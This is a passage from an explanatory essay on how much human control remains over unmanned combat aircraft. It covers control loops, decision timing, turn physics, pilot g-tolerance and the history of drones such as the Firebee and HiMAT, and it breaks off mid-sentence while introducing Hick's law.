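# Human control of unmanned combat aircraft and the timing limits of human decision-making

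## What does it mean for a person to control an unmanned combat aircraft?

An unmanned combat aircraft is a reusable aircraft with no person on board that carries weapons or directly supports an attack. It differs from a cruise missile, which destroys itself at the end of its flight. Some unmanned combat aircraft are remotely piloted, meaning a person flies or steers them over a radio link. Others follow a route and instructions that people prepared beforehand, and newer designs leave more in-flight choices to software. People help operate all of them, but what those people control and how quickly they must act vary between aircraft and from one minute of a flight to the next.

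Armed forces first flew unmanned aircraft in large numbers as target drones, radio-controlled aircraft on which gunners practised from the 1930s. In the 1960s the United States fitted cameras to a jet-powered target drone and sent it on reconnaissance flights over Vietnam. Sparrow's *Killer robots* distinguishes such remotely piloted vehicles from their descendants, which can take off, reach an objective and return with little or no human control. NATO forces used unmanned aircraft over Kosovo to watch and designate targets, and armed Predators fired missiles at ground targets during the invasion of Afghanistan. *You Can Be My Wingman Anytime* (2015), which Squadron Leader Easthope wrote as a student at the Canadian Forces College, points out that the strikes on al-Qaeda and the Taliban in Afghanistan and Pakistan took place where the enemy could not contest the air. Designers now intend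 unmanned jets for contested airspace. Jennings's *Rise of the robots* describes the British-led Tempest fighter and its "loyal wingmen", unmanned aircraft that accompany a crewed fighter, as designed around autonomy. The US Air Force has a similar programme, Collaborative Combat Aircraft.

### Four tasks in one cockpit

A pilot on board a fighter performs four tasks together and rarely needs to distinguish them. First, the pilot keeps the aircraft stable by correcting small disturbances before they cause a loss of control. Second, the pilot steers it to a chosen heading, height and speed. Third, the pilot chooses tactics, such as whether to close with an opponent or retreat, and from which side to approach. Fourth, the pilot authorises an attack by deciding that a particular object is a proper target and that a particular weapon may be used against it.

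The National Academies' *Control Technologies*, a chapter of a US study from 2000, similarly divides control of both crewed and unmanned aircraft into three layers. The lowest, the "inner loop", keeps the aircraft stable and holds the speed, height, heading or path that the layer above commands. That layer, vehicle management, runs the flight in sequence from power-up to landing and deals with faults and fuel. The highest, mission management, plans and carries out the work of a group of aircraft, including attack patterns, evasion and the response to losses. *Control Technologies* found automation most firmly established in the inner loop. Vehicle management relied on "if-then-else" rules that experts wrote for each case. People did most of the mission management from training and experience, and the chapter predicted no revolution there for two decades.

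This hierarchy has no separate place for the decision to attack, which a control engineer may reasonably treat as one more mission function. But the consequences of an attack differ from those of tactical decisions, and armed forces treat the decision differently. They call the power to permit the firing of a particular weapon "weapon release authority", and they can withhold it from a pilot who is free to make every other decision.

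An imagined mission shows how a person and software can divide the four tasks. An operator in a ground station uses a stick, a throttle and a camera picture to fly an unmanned jet from a coastal airfield. Software keeps the aircraft stable from takeoff. Ten minutes later the operator draws a patrol area on a map and lets go of the stick, and software takes over the steering. After forty minutes the radar picks up two aircraft that do not identify themselves. The operator chooses the tactics, which are to approach from the north, stay well back and keep watching. Then one of the two aircraft turns and launches a missile. The operator selects a defensive mode, which hands tactics to software as well, and the software chooses the turns, the decoys and the direction of escape.

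The operator still controls permission to shoot. When the software proposes a shot at the aircraft that fired, a symbol appears on the operator's screen, and no missile launches until the operator has checked the target's identification with a commander and approved that one missile.

Half an hour later, a salvo of cruise missiles heads for the airfield. The commander sets a block of airspace over the sea and a ten-minute period. Within those limits, the aircraft may fire at anything whose speed, height and radar return match a cruise missile's, unless the operator stops it. Software now authorises attacks under conditions that a person set, more than an hour after it took over stability. When the ten minutes end, the authority to approve attacks returns to the operator.

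Real aircraft already divide the work this way. In the remotely piloted aircraft that Easthope described, software handled much of take-off, transit, loiter and landing while an operator monitored it, and the operator took direct control for sudden manoeuvres and any use of weapons. Software can also take over tasks when a pilot is on board. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, cite the automatic ground collision avoidance system, which can take control of a crewed military aircraft when a disoriented pilot is about to fly into the ground. They argue that it is meaningless to call a machine autonomous without naming the task. Nobody would regulate a landmine and a toaster alike, even though both use very simple switches and work without a person once someone has set them.

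### In, on and out of the loop

Discussions of human control usually turn on three phrases, which Scharre and Horowitz define by the relationship between person and machine and not by how clever the machine is. A machine with a human in the loop performs its function for a time, then stops and waits for a person before it continues. With a human on the loop, it performs the function by itself while a person monitors it and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene. The phrases can describe any task, but they matter most for the decision to attack, where they come to this:

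- **Human in the loop:** the machine cannot attack until a person approves that attack.
- **Human on the loop:** the machine attacks unless a supervising person stops it in time.
- **Human out of the loop:** once activated, the machine selects and attacks targets with no person able to step in.

In the imagined mission, the operator was in the loop for the single missile and on the loop for the ten minutes over the sea. Suppose the radio link fails in the fifth minute and the aircraft carries on under its last orders. The human is then out of the loop, although nobody chose this and the software has not changed. The Conversation's *We need to keep humans in the loop when robots fight wars* raises the same problem for Taranis, a British experimental unmanned jet. It was not clear whether Taranis would loiter until the signal came back or return to base if its link broke, or what it would do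 under attack.

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that already had defensive weapons with a supervised attack mode, used to protect bases and vehicles against attacks that come too fast for a person to respond. US Defense Department policy has never required that a human always be in the loop, as Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) points out, although US officials often assure audiences that it does.

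Part of the trouble is that "loop" can mean different things. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites technology companies and legal scholars who still rely on phrases that use the word, including some for whom "the loop" is simply a decision-making process that an algorithm runs. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of the AMRAAM, a radar-guided air-to-air missile. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and launches the missile, which flies to a set volume of air, switches on its own radar, finds the target and works out the interception. The pilot is in the loop if the term refers to the decision to launch, but not if it refers to the missile's guidance.

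The Conversation also distinguishes between a "policy loop", in which people control the rules that a weapon mechanically follows, and a "firing loop", in which they control each act of firing. In the imagined mission, the commander kept control of policy by writing the rules for the cruise missile defence, while the operator was left with only a chance to veto each firing.

### Boyd's loop and what it means to get inside it

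Writers on air combat use "loop" in another sense, which comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and later strategic theorist. Boyd's loop has four parts: observe, orient, decide, act. For example, a pilot observes an opponent's aircraft begin to roll. The pilot then orients, using training, experience and whatever else he or she knows about the fight to recognize the start of a hard left turn. The pilot decides to climb instead of following, and acts by pulling back the stick. This changes the situation for both sides, and the cycle begins again.

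The idea grew out of aircraft design. Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010) reports that in an August 1976 briefing, Boyd called for fighters that could both lose and gain energy (speed and height together) faster than an opponent while outturning him. Until about the late 1960s, designers had concentrated on gaining energy, but Boyd saw that losing it quickly was just as useful. A defender who slows abruptly in a turn can make a pursuer fly past and end up in front of him.

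In his collected briefings, *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd then generalised from the dogfight to conflict as a whole, with examples ranging from the F-86 and MiG-15 fighters over Korea to the German campaign of 1940. Boyd argued that to win, one should operate at a faster tempo than the adversary or, better, "get inside" the adversary's loop. Suppose that a defender needs three seconds to see a change, understand it, choose a reply and carry it out, and that the attacker changes the situation every two seconds. By the time the defender carries out each reply, the situation it was meant for has changed. Boyd expected an opponent in this position to become confused, overreacting to some things and underreacting to others.

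Easthope gives the common reading of the OODA loop, in which the pilot who completes the four steps sooner gains the advantage. In his slides, Boyd wanted both to compress one's own time and to stretch out the adversary's, by clouding or distorting what the adversary observes and interfering with his actions. *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, from a Marine Corps University journal, opens with a passage in which he aims to enmesh the adversary in uncertainty, doubt and mistrust. On this reading, a side that reacts slowly but deceives well could get inside the loop of a faster one. Boyd left room for the disagreement. According to Slightly East of New's *Influence strategies*, in the 319 slides he made before his last briefing, "OODA loop" stands by itself on only five pages and he never defines it; elsewhere it nearly always follows the word "inside".

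### Time available and time required

Boyd's loop compares the time two opponents take to act. Human control requires a slightly different comparison, between the time a situation allows for a response and the time a person needs to respond. Engineers who study nuclear power station operators have defined both times carefully, and their definitions apply to aircraft with little change.

In 2007 guidance on what operators must do during a fire, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, defined available time as the period from the cue for an action to the moment when harm follows if nobody takes it. Against this it set the time an operator needs, which has two parts: diagnosis time, for examining the data and deciding to act, and implementation time, for carrying the action out and checking that it worked. For a person who controls an aircraft by radio, the delay of the link comes on top,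 once for the picture to arrive and once for the command to go back:

*time required = delay of the picture + time to notice and decide + time to give the command + delay of the command + time for the aircraft to respond*

A person can control an event only if the time available exceeds this sum. Enough time does not guarantee control, since an operator with misleading information may still make the wrong decision.

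In an example with invented figures, the software in the supervised defence over the sea displays each intended shot five seconds before firing. The picture takes half a second to reach the operator, who needs three seconds to notice it and decide, and another half second to press the button. The command then takes half a second to travel back. If the aircraft responds at once, the veto arrives with half a second to spare. If another alert distracts the operator for one second, the veto arrives half a second after the missile has been fired.

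A person who succeeds under ideal conditions may therefore fail often in practice. Under the NRC guidance, an action is feasible if an operator can complete it within the available time, and one success in three attempts is enough to show that. It is reliable only if different crews can repeat it under varying conditions with a high rate of success. The time required and the time available both vary, so a single estimate of each can mislead. A later study for the NRC looked for ways to estimate the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

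When the decision time starts also matters. The guidance distinguishes reactive actions, in which operators must first diagnose a change in the plant, from preventive ones, which they take without further diagnosis as soon as they enter the fire procedure. The commander who marked out a block of air over the sea similarly made most of the decision before the first cruise missile came within range. Deciding early allows more time but means deciding with less information, and the commander could not know what else might fly through that block of air.

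The time available differs greatly among the four tasks. An unstable aircraft may need correction within a fraction of a second, while a person deciding whether to attack may have minutes in one engagement and a few seconds in another. The time also depends on distance. Easthope estimated that a delay of fractions of a second can lose a fight within visual range, where pilots can see each other, and that a delay of seconds can lose one beyond visual range, where they rely on sensors and missiles.

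### The claim as a chain

The belief that combat is becoming too fast for people extends beyond aircraft. *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that Chinese military academics have speculated about a "battlefield singularity", a point at which the pace of combat outruns human decisions. The more specific argument about unmanned combat aircraft is that, without a pilot on board, they can manoeuvre harder, which leaves people less time to make decisions and therefore less control.

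The argument starts from the limits of the pilot's body. Load factor is the lift on an aircraft divided by its weight, and pilots express it in g. At 9 g a pilot feels nine times normal weight, and high g can drain blood from the brain until the pilot loses consciousness. Without a pilot aboard, the designer no longer has to respect that limit. Easthope, who doubted that unmanned aircraft would replace fighter pilots, accepted that they could turn at higher g, both momentarily and in a sustained turn. The National Academies committee expected operators to fly them more aggressively than crewed aircraft and closer to the physical limits of the airframe. According to the argument, if aircraft turn harder, positions in a fight change faster and there is less time to make a decision. Once there is less time than a person needs, software has to make the decision.

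Each "so" in the chain marks a separate claim. The step from an empty cockpit to harder manoeuvres assumes that designers will use the freedom for turning rather than for range, payload or a lower price. The step from harder manoeuvres to less time assumes that turning sets the pace of air combat, rather than missile speed or the distance at which one side detects the other. The last step assumes that the human decision has to fall within the shortened interval, and leaves unclear whether the person loses control over stability, steering or tactics, or loses the authority to attack.

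## What can an aircraft do without a pilot on board that it could not do before?

Without a pilot on board, an aircraft can make turns that would knock a pilot unconscious. It also needs no canopy, ejection seat or oxygen supply, and a commander can send it where the risk to a crew would be unacceptable. The argument that unmanned combat aircraft become too fast for human control depends mainly on the harder turns, whose advantage can be estimated with simple mechanics.

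### The geometry of a turn

An aircraft turns by banking, which tilts its lift sideways. In a level turn the vertical part of the lift still has to balance the weight, while the horizontal part pulls the aircraft round the circle. If the aircraft has mass *m* and load factor *n*, its lift is *n* times its weight *mg*, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The vertical part equals *mg*, so by Pythagoras's theorem the horizontal part equals *mg*√(*n*² − 1). A body that moves at speed *v* round a circle of radius *r* needs an inward force of *mv*²/*r*. Equating the two forces and cancelling the mass gives the radius:

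*r = v² / (g√(n² − 1))*

Dividing the speed by the radius gives the turn rate, in radians per second:

*turn rate = g√(n² − 1) / v*

At 250 metres per second, about 900 kilometres an hour, the formulas give these values:

| Load factor | Radius of turn | Turn rate | Time to reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 g | 2,250 m | 6° per second | 28 s |
| 6 g | 1,077 m | 13° per second | 13.5 s |
| 9 g | 712 m | 20° per second | 9 s |
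| 12 g | 533 m | 27° per second | 6.7 s |
| 20 g | 319 m | 45° per second | 4 s |

A fighter that could turn at 20 g would therefore fly a circle less than half as wide as a 9 g fighter's and reverse direction five seconds sooner, which can decide which aircraft ends up behind the other in a dogfight. At the same load factor, halving an aircraft's speed also cuts its turn radius to a quarter, which is one reason small, slow aircraft can be awkward opponents for fast ones.

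### What high g does to a pilot

In a hard turn, the pilot's blood becomes heavier. The heart has to raise it about 30 centimetres to reach the brain, which at 1 g lowers blood pressure by about 23 millimetres of mercury. This loss grows in proportion to the g-load, so with a peak pressure of 120 millimetres at the heart, almost nothing remains at the brain by 5 g. Centrifuge trials, which spin volunteers on a long arm, support this rough estimate. Most people who sit relaxed and unprotected lose their sight and then consciousness between 4 and 6 g.

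Sight usually fails before consciousness because the pressure inside the eyeball resists the incoming blood. If the load builds slowly, the pilot notices colours fading and the field of view narrowing, and can ease the turn. The brain holds enough oxygen for around five seconds, so a pilot who goes from 1 g to 9 g in a second or two may instead feel well for a moment and then pass out with no dimming of vision. The reflexes that raise blood pressure take longer than those few seconds to respond.

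Pilots have two main defences against high g. An anti-g suit inflates bladders around the legs and abdomen to keep blood from pooling there, which adds roughly 1 to 1.5 g of tolerance. In the straining manoeuvre, which adds several more g, the pilot tenses the legs and abdomen and pushes the breath against a closed throat, taking a quick breath about every three seconds. With both, a trained pilot can withstand about 9 g for a short time. Straining is exhausting, and a pilot who starts too late loses much of the benefit.

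When these defences fail, the pilot passes out, which aviators call g-induced loss of consciousness (G-LOC). In centrifuge trials, people typically remain unconscious for about twelve seconds and then confused for about another twelve. An aircraft in a 45-degree dive at 250 metres per second loses more than four kilometres of height in those 24 seconds.

Milder episodes can also be dangerous. King's College London's *Aircrew conditioning programme aids pilots in their fight against high G forces* recounts the death of Jon Egging, an experienced pilot with the Royal Air Force's Red Arrows display team, who crashed after a display in 2011. The inquest found that he might have suffered "almost loss of consciousness", which briefly incapacitates a person without making them fully pass out. In a 2017 survey by King's and the RAF Centre of Aviation Medicine, 14.8 per cent of participating aircrew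 reported at least one episode of full G-LOC. The true share may be higher, because the survey relied on self-reports and people can forget an episode of G-LOC.

Published figures for the g-force a pilot can withstand vary widely, and the choice of figure changes how much an unmanned aircraft appears to gain. David Williams, an aerospace engineer at the Illinois Institute of Technology, told IIT Magazine that F-16 pilots can withstand 6 g for short bursts with special equipment, and that an unmanned aircraft turning at 9 g would outmanoeuvre them. On those figures, the unmanned aircraft turns 50 percent faster. But the F-16 is also a 9 g aircraft, and its pilots reach 9 g briefly. Bookstaber puts the human limit at 10 g in *Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicles*, a paper from the late 1990s that argues for replacing pilots. A 9 g unmanned aircraft therefore has no advantage in a single turn over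 a fit pilot at the start of a fight. It gains one after the pilot has been straining for several minutes, because it can still turn as hard as before.

Pilots can tolerate much less negative g than positive g. When an aircraft pushes its nose down sharply, blood rushes towards the pilot's head, and Bookstaber sets the limit at −3 g. Fighter pilots who want to dive hard therefore roll upside down first and then pull back on the stick. An unmanned aircraft with a structure equally strong in both directions could push straight down without taking time to roll.

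### Why removing the pilot does not by itself produce a 20 g turn

With or without a pilot, an aircraft needs lift equal to 20 times its weight to make a 20 g turn. Lift grows with the square of speed. If a fighter's wing can produce at most 9 g at 250 metres per second, the aircraft must fly about one and a half times as fast to reach 20 g with the same wing at the same height. That speed, 373 metres per second, is faster than sound. The aircraft then turns at 30 degrees a second instead of 20, but the radius of its turning circle is almost unchanged, at 709 metres instead of 712. To fly the 319-metre circle in the table, it needs more than twice as much lift at the original speed, which requires a much larger wing or a much lighter aircraft.

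The structure has to carry that lift, so bending loads at the wing root rise in proportion to the load factor, as do the loads on every bracket and pylon. A 150-kilogram missile loads its mounting with the equivalent of 1.35 tonnes at 9 g and 3 tonnes at 20 g. Bookstaber reports that ordinary turbines go out of round and fail above 20 g, which would make the engine the next limit once the pilot is removed.

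Lift and structure limit how hard an aircraft can turn for a moment, but thrust limits how hard it can turn without slowing down or losing height, because producing lift also produces drag. At a given speed this drag grows roughly with the square of the lift, so a 20 g turn produces about five times as much of this drag as a 9 g turn. Suppose an aircraft has thrust equal to its weight, and its lift in a very hard turn is five times its drag. If its wing can produce at most 20 g at 250 metres per second, the drag at the start of a 20 g turn at that speed is four times the weight. After two seconds the aircraft has slowed to about 205 metres per second, and the wing can produce less than 14 g. Such a turn could still make a missile miss in its last moments of flight, but against another fighter it leaves the aircraft with little speed for the next turn.

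*Teledyne Ryan AQM-103 Firebee* describes a test aircraft that the US Air Force made in 1974 by strengthening a single reconnaissance drone to withstand 10 g. Even with no pilot on board, it could hold level turns at only 6 g, well below the load its structure could bear.

### Why top speed hardly depends on the pilot

A pilot in steady, straight flight feels 1 g at any speed, just as a passenger in an airliner does. An aircraft reaches its top speed when drag equals thrust, and drag rises steeply near the speed of sound as shock waves form around the aircraft. Heat also becomes a problem at higher speeds. Eleven kilometres up, where the air is about −56 °C, air brought to rest against the nose warms to around 117 °C at Mach 2, twice the speed of sound, and to more than 330 °C at Mach 3. Skins, seals and engine parts have to withstand these temperatures with or without a crew.

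A canopy adds drag, and a crew needs cooling and a pressurised cabin, so Bookstaber thought unmanned designs might suit hypersonic flight, at more than five times the speed of sound. But an unmanned aircraft is not necessarily fast. The US Air Force gives a maximum speed of Mach 0.92 for its BQM-167A, a remotely controlled target, whereas crewed fighters were already passing Mach 2 in the 1950s. The target is slower because its job required only a cheap, subsonic aircraft.

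### The Firebee and HiMAT

The best-known early contest between an unmanned aircraft and crewed fighters involved the Firebee, a jet-powered target drone that had also carried cameras over Vietnam. Isegoria's *As usual, nobody liked a smart robot* (2023) reproduces the story from David Hambling's book *Swarm Troopers*. The basic drone could pull only about 3 g, but engineers modified one to pull 6 g for several seconds at a time. In 1971 they challenged Commander John C. Smith, who led the US Navy's Top Gun school for fighter pilots, to shoot it down. Smith and his wingman attacked repeatedly in F-4 Phantoms, firing two radar-guided Sparrow missiles and two heat-seeking Sidewinders, but all four missed. The unarmed Firebee kept circling into a firing position behind them.

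This is a single trial, reported second-hand, and the Firebee's performance figures are uncertain. The Yanks Air Museum's *BQM-34A Firebee* lists 7 g turns at high speed for the standard target version, more than the 6 g Hambling gives for the modified drone. Part of the difference might be that one figure is a peak and the other is sustained. Hambling also writes that 6 g put the drone roughly level with crewed fighters, so it did not win by turning harder than a person could bear.

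Its small size and low weight probably helped more. The National Museum of the US Air Force's *Ryan BQM-34 Firebee* describes an aircraft with a wingspan of less than 13 feet (4 metres) and a loaded weight of 2,062 pounds (935 kilograms), a small fraction of a Phantom's. Its engine produced 1,700 pounds of thrust, more than four-fifths of that weight. The pilots had to find and hit a very small target that could turn about as well as their own aircraft.

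The 1971 result also suggests that a remote operator can keep up with an agile unmanned aircraft. People on the ground chose the tactics and flew the Firebee over a radio link. Despite the delay in that link, they outmanoeuvred the head of Top Gun, who was on board his own aircraft.

NASA and the US Air Force went further with HiMAT (Highly Maneuverable Aircraft Technology), a programme described in *A look back....Rockwell Highly Maneuverable Aircraft Technology* by Tony Landis of the Air Force Materiel Command's history office. In the 1970s, new composite materials and computerised flight controls let engineers design fighters that could exceed what pilots were known to tolerate. To test such a design without a pilot on board, NASA and the Air Force paid Rockwell $17.3 million for two remotely piloted jets at 44 per cent of full scale. A B-52 bomber carried each HiMAT into the air and released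 it, and a NASA test pilot flew it from a ground station. Ground computers could also bypass the pilot's stick and command set manoeuvres, so that the aircraft flew a test turn the same way each time.

HiMAT's main goal was a sustained 8 g turn at Mach 0.9 and 25,000 feet (7,600 metres). Such a turn has a radius of about one kilometre and a rate of 16 degrees a second. Many fighters could briefly turn that fast, but sustaining the turn takes a great deal of thrust and a low-drag wing, and it would soon exhaust a pilot. HiMAT first demonstrated an 8 g turn in February 1982 and reached its top speed of Mach 1.45 that May.

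Landis calls HiMAT's contributions "mixed". The aerodynamics were as good as predicted or better, but the system was more complex than expected, and its small size limited what engineers could learn from it. The two aircraft made 26 flights in total, and each flight could involve six pilots: two in the B-52, one at the ground controls, two in a chase aircraft with backup controls, and one in a second chase aircraft. On one flight a decoder failed, the backup pilot had to take over, and the aircraft landed on its belly.

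HiMAT also let engineers try a risky design without endangering a test pilot, as NASA had done in 1973 with a three-eighths-scale model of the F-15. The Air Force Flight Test Center's *October 12, 1973* describes how researchers dropped the remotely controlled model from a helicopter to study extreme manoeuvres. Both unmanned aircraft served largely to improve crewed ones. Landis traces work from HiMAT into the programme that produced the F-22, a crewed fighter.

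### From 20 g proposals to cheaper jets

By the late 1990s, advocates of unmanned combat aircraft expected much more than 8 g. Bookstaber wrote that engineers could readily design airframes for 20 g in either direction. *Teaching a New Dog Old Tricks* (Flade, 2000) reported that aeronautical engineers thought 15 to 20 g possible with existing materials, and that a 20 g aircraft might out-turn enemy missiles and fighters. Flade, a US Air Force lieutenant colonel then studying at the Army War College, predicted that unmanned aircraft would make the F-35, still in development as the Joint Strike Fighter, obsolete by 2016.

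Flade's evidence for high g was weaker than his prediction. He presents HiMAT as performing aerobatics that no crewed aircraft could match, but its goal was only 8 g. He also cites the F-102, an old fighter that the Air Force had converted into a target and that could pull 12 g without a pilot. At the same speed, a 12 g turn has a radius about a quarter smaller than a 9 g turn. But Flade argued that converting existing fighters would bring only minor improvements, and that large ones required an aircraft designed from the start to fly without a pilot.

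The University of Pretoria's *F16 modified into a drone* (2013) reports that an unmanned F-16 flew at 7 g in a test, although the type could fly at 9 g.

The new jets of the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme were designed to fly without a pilot on board, but their makers have promoted them for qualities other than speed or manoeuvrability. FlightGlobal's coverage of the first flight of General Atomics' YFQ-42A in August 2025 focused on cost and development time and gave no load factor or top speed. For the competing YFQ-44A, which Anduril developed from its Fury jet, Built In's *AI Fighter Jets Are Here* gives a ceiling of 50,000 feet (15,000 metres) and a top speed of Mach 0.95, well below that of the crewed fighters it is meant to accompany. Built In's description of the MQ-28 Ghost Bat, Boeing's unmanned companion for fighters, focuses on navigating complex airspace, coordinating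 with other aircraft and switching between roles. Even if these jets can match the 9 g of an F-16, they will turn no more tightly than the fighters beside them at the same speed.

Price is the larger difference. General Atomics and Anduril have both suggested a price of less than $20 million per unmanned aircraft, according to FlightGlobal, against about $78 million for an F-35A, so an air force could buy nearly four for the price of one F-35. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, told reporters that smaller and cheaper unmanned jets were the direction to take, and Fortune (2024) linked the shift toward them to delays and cost overruns on the F-35.

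One of Flade's sources, an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, expected an unmanned combat aircraft to cost about $11 million in 1999 dollars, or roughly $20 million today. If manufacturers keep to their suggested prices, the cost forecast will have been much more accurate than the forecast of 20 g.

### What designers bought instead of tighter turns

Leaving out the pilot saves weight, which a designer can use in several ways. Flade says that the pilot and supporting equipment account for 15 per cent of a modern fighter's payload weight and half of its cost, and that engineers could shrink an aircraft by as much as 40 per cent while keeping the same range and weapons. Bookstaber says that displays, controls and life support take up 40 per cent of a fighter's weight and volume, which seems too high for the equipment alone. Flade's 40 per cent is easier to believe because one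 weight saving leads to others. A lighter aircraft needs a smaller wing and engine, the smaller engine burns less fuel, and carrying less fuel saves more weight.

Strengthening the structure for 20 g would use up much of this weight saving, as would the larger wing and engine that such turns need. Using the weight for fuel instead would give the aircraft more range or more time on patrol on every flight, whereas the extra strength would help only in the few seconds of a very hard turn. Bookstaber pointed out that an unmanned aircraft able to refuel in the air would also not have to return because of pilot fatigue.

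Designers can also change the aircraft's shape. Because it needs no canopy or view over the nose, they can put the engine intake on top of the fuselage, where it is hidden from radars on the ground, and remove the vertical tail. Both changes make the aircraft harder to detect, which may protect it better in an attack on well-defended targets than a tight turn after the enemy has fired.

Air forces also save on training, because operators can practise in simulators while the aircraft stay in storage. Flade cites studies that projected the running costs of an unmanned combat aircraft to be 75 per cent below those of an F-16 squadron. The savings so far seem more modest. In an article that TechCentral republished in 2025, Arun Dawson, a doctoral researcher at King's College London, cites a 2011 study that put the lifetime cost of a surveillance drone at roughly half that of a comparable crewed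 aircraft. That estimate draws on experience, although surveillance drones are a poor guide to the cost of combat jets.

Losses are more acceptable when an aircraft is cheap and has no crew. Bookstaber calculated the costs for a $15 million unmanned aircraft that delivers the same explosive load as two cruise missiles at $750,000 each. The aircraft would still be cheaper than the missiles if enemy defences destroyed one in every twenty sorties. No air force could ask pilots to accept those odds for long, because after 14 such missions a pilot would more likely than not be dead or captured. Commanders can plan differently when nobody is on board, and Fortune describes scenarios in which swarms of unmanned aircraft attack enemy defences first to open the way for others.

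The designers of today's unmanned jets follow a precedent from the 1970s. Besides the 6 g Firebee, the Air Force tested armed versions that could switch between strike, reconnaissance and electronic warfare. *Firebee*, a short film from the Air Force Research Laboratory (Lewis, 2026), connects that flexible design to a later programme for low-cost aircraft, which produced the XQ-67A. General Atomics then developed the YFQ-42A from the XQ-67A. The laboratory thus traces its new fighter to the adaptable Firebee, and the film presents the 6 g version as a separate experiment.

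### Why a tight turn is worth less than it was

A hard turn was an excellent defence against early missiles. In HistoryNet's account of a 1965 fight over Vietnam, the American airman Batson recalled that the AIM-9B Sidewinder could follow a target only through a 3 g turn and had to be fired from a narrow cone behind the target's tail. A fighter that turned at 6 g could escape it. Each extra g therefore helped a pilot avoid a shot or get behind an opponent to take one.

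Missiles have no pilot either, and their designers have since taken advantage of this. Many guided missiles use proportional navigation, which means they turn at a rate proportional to how fast the line from missile to target is rotating. With the usual settings, such a missile needs about two to three times the sideways acceleration of a steadily turning target to hit it. That is 18 to 27 g against a 9 g fighter and 40 to 60 g against a 20 g fighter. Modern short-range missiles can manoeuvre at several tens of g, so they can follow the 9 g fighter without reaching their limit and may well catch the 20 g one too. Flade's aircraft that out-turns missiles is most plausible at the end of a long shot, when the missile's motor has burned out and it has lost much of its speed. Modern short-range missiles can also lock on from ahead or from the side, so a pilot no longer needs to out-turn an opponent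 before firing.

A tighter turn is less valuable at long range. At 50 kilometres, the difference between a 712-metre turning circle and a 319-metre one is less than a hundredth of the distance between the aircraft. A missile that averages 1,000 metres per second takes 50 seconds to cross that gap, and the 20 g aircraft finishes turning away five seconds sooner. Those five seconds might be enough to escape a missile at the edge of its range. But seeing the enemy first or carrying a longer-range missile can be worth far more, and neither depends on how many g the airframe can bear.

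Bookstaber undermined his own case for high-g aircraft by arguing that a pilot's eyes had little value because modern fighter pilots rarely see their enemy. If so, the tight turns he promised also have little value, since they matter most when the two aircraft are close. Pilots' work has changed accordingly. In Scientific American's *Future “Top Guns” Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft*, the strategist Peter Singer reports that fighter pilots describe themselves less as stick-and-throttle flyers than as managers who make the main decisions in a battle.

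However, close combat could return. Long-range missiles are useful only if the crew knows what it is shooting at, and over Vietnam crews often had to fly within sight of a target to identify it. In HistoryNet's account, the Phantom crews planned for the leading aircraft to identify the MiGs by eye before the second fired its radar-guided missile.

Stealth might have a similar effect by shortening the distance at which fighters can detect each other. In *Nightfall*, Byrnes (2014), a US Air Force captain, based his case for unmanned fighters on this possibility. His imagined aircraft, the FQ-X, evades the enemy's radar and missiles, closes to gun range and uses both positive and negative g to outmanoeuvre a crewed fighter. It then destroys an engine with a precisely aimed shell. Byrnes put the price of two shells at $20, compared with about $300,000 for a short-range missile.

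A 20 g turn would be a great advantage in that fight, but the FQ-X would first have to survive the approach. Byrnes gives it radar-bending materials, defences against missiles and a structure of carbon nanotubes, several of which existed only in laboratories when he wrote. An air force that could build such a stealthy aircraft could also use the stealth to fire a missile from farther away, with less risk and less need for an exceptionally strong airframe.

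### Do pilots cut performance by 80 per cent?

Dawson makes a much larger claim about the pilot's body in TechCentral. He writes that, by some estimates, pilots reduce an aircraft's "kinematic performance" (its ability to manoeuvre, accelerate and keep up a high speed) by as much as 80 per cent. He names no source for the figure and acknowledges that it may be disputed.

Taken literally, an 80 per cent reduction means that the same aircraft would perform five times as well without a pilot. A 9 g fighter flying at 250 metres per second would have to turn at 100 degrees a second, which requires about 45 g. According to Bookstaber, ordinary turbines fail at less than half that load. The claim is even less plausible for speed, since a fighter that reaches Mach 1.6 with a pilot would have to reach Mach 8 without one.

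The number could reflect a smaller claim, that removing the pilot would *raise* the load limit by 80 per cent. A 9 g aircraft would then become a 16 g one, which is within the range that Flade's engineers thought possible, and the pilot would be reducing the aircraft's potential by about 44 per cent. Comparing a 20 g airframe with a person who can stand only 4 g also gives exactly 80 per cent, but that limit applies to someone sitting relaxed without an anti-g suit, and no air force sends pilots into combat in that condition.

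A fairer comparison is between a trained pilot, who can tolerate 9 g, and the 20 g airframe of the 1990s proposals. At 250 metres per second, the pilot's limit reduces the aircraft's turn rate by about 55 per cent, but only if the wing can produce the lift for a 20 g turn, and only until the aircraft slows down. Carrying a pilot has almost no effect on top speed in level flight.

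## How long does a human decision take, and how much time does air combat leave?

A fighter that could turn at 20 g would reverse direction in four seconds instead of nine. Whether a person could still keep control with five fewer seconds depends on what they have to do in that time. People can press a button at an expected signal in about a fifth of a second and pick one of several practised responses in about half a second. But they often need ten seconds or more to work out what an unfamiliar object is doing and how to respond.

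### From reaction to choice

The quickest deliberate response is a simple reaction, with one expected signal and one possible reply. A healthy adult typically presses a key 0.2 to 0.25 seconds after an expected light comes on, and training shortens this only slightly.

Even that delay is too long for a pilot to keep some aircraft stable. The Taiwanese outlet NOWnews explains in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) that the F-16's designers made it naturally unstable, so its flight controls have to adjust the control surfaces constantly. If a disturbance doubles every quarter of a second, it has doubled about once before a pilot's hand starts to move, and it keeps growing while the correction takes effect. F-16 pilots have therefore always left stability to the flight controls, while they steer, choose tactics and fire.

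Choosing between responses takes longer. In 1885 Merkel, a German philosopher, had people rest ten fingers on ten keys and lift the one that matched a numeral. Arabic numerals stood for the fingers of the right hand and Roman numerals for those of the left. The British psychologist William Hick later analysed Merkel's data alongside his own. As the review *Information Theory and Cognition* recounts, he found that response time rose with the logarithm of the number of choices. The usual modern form of Hick's law is:

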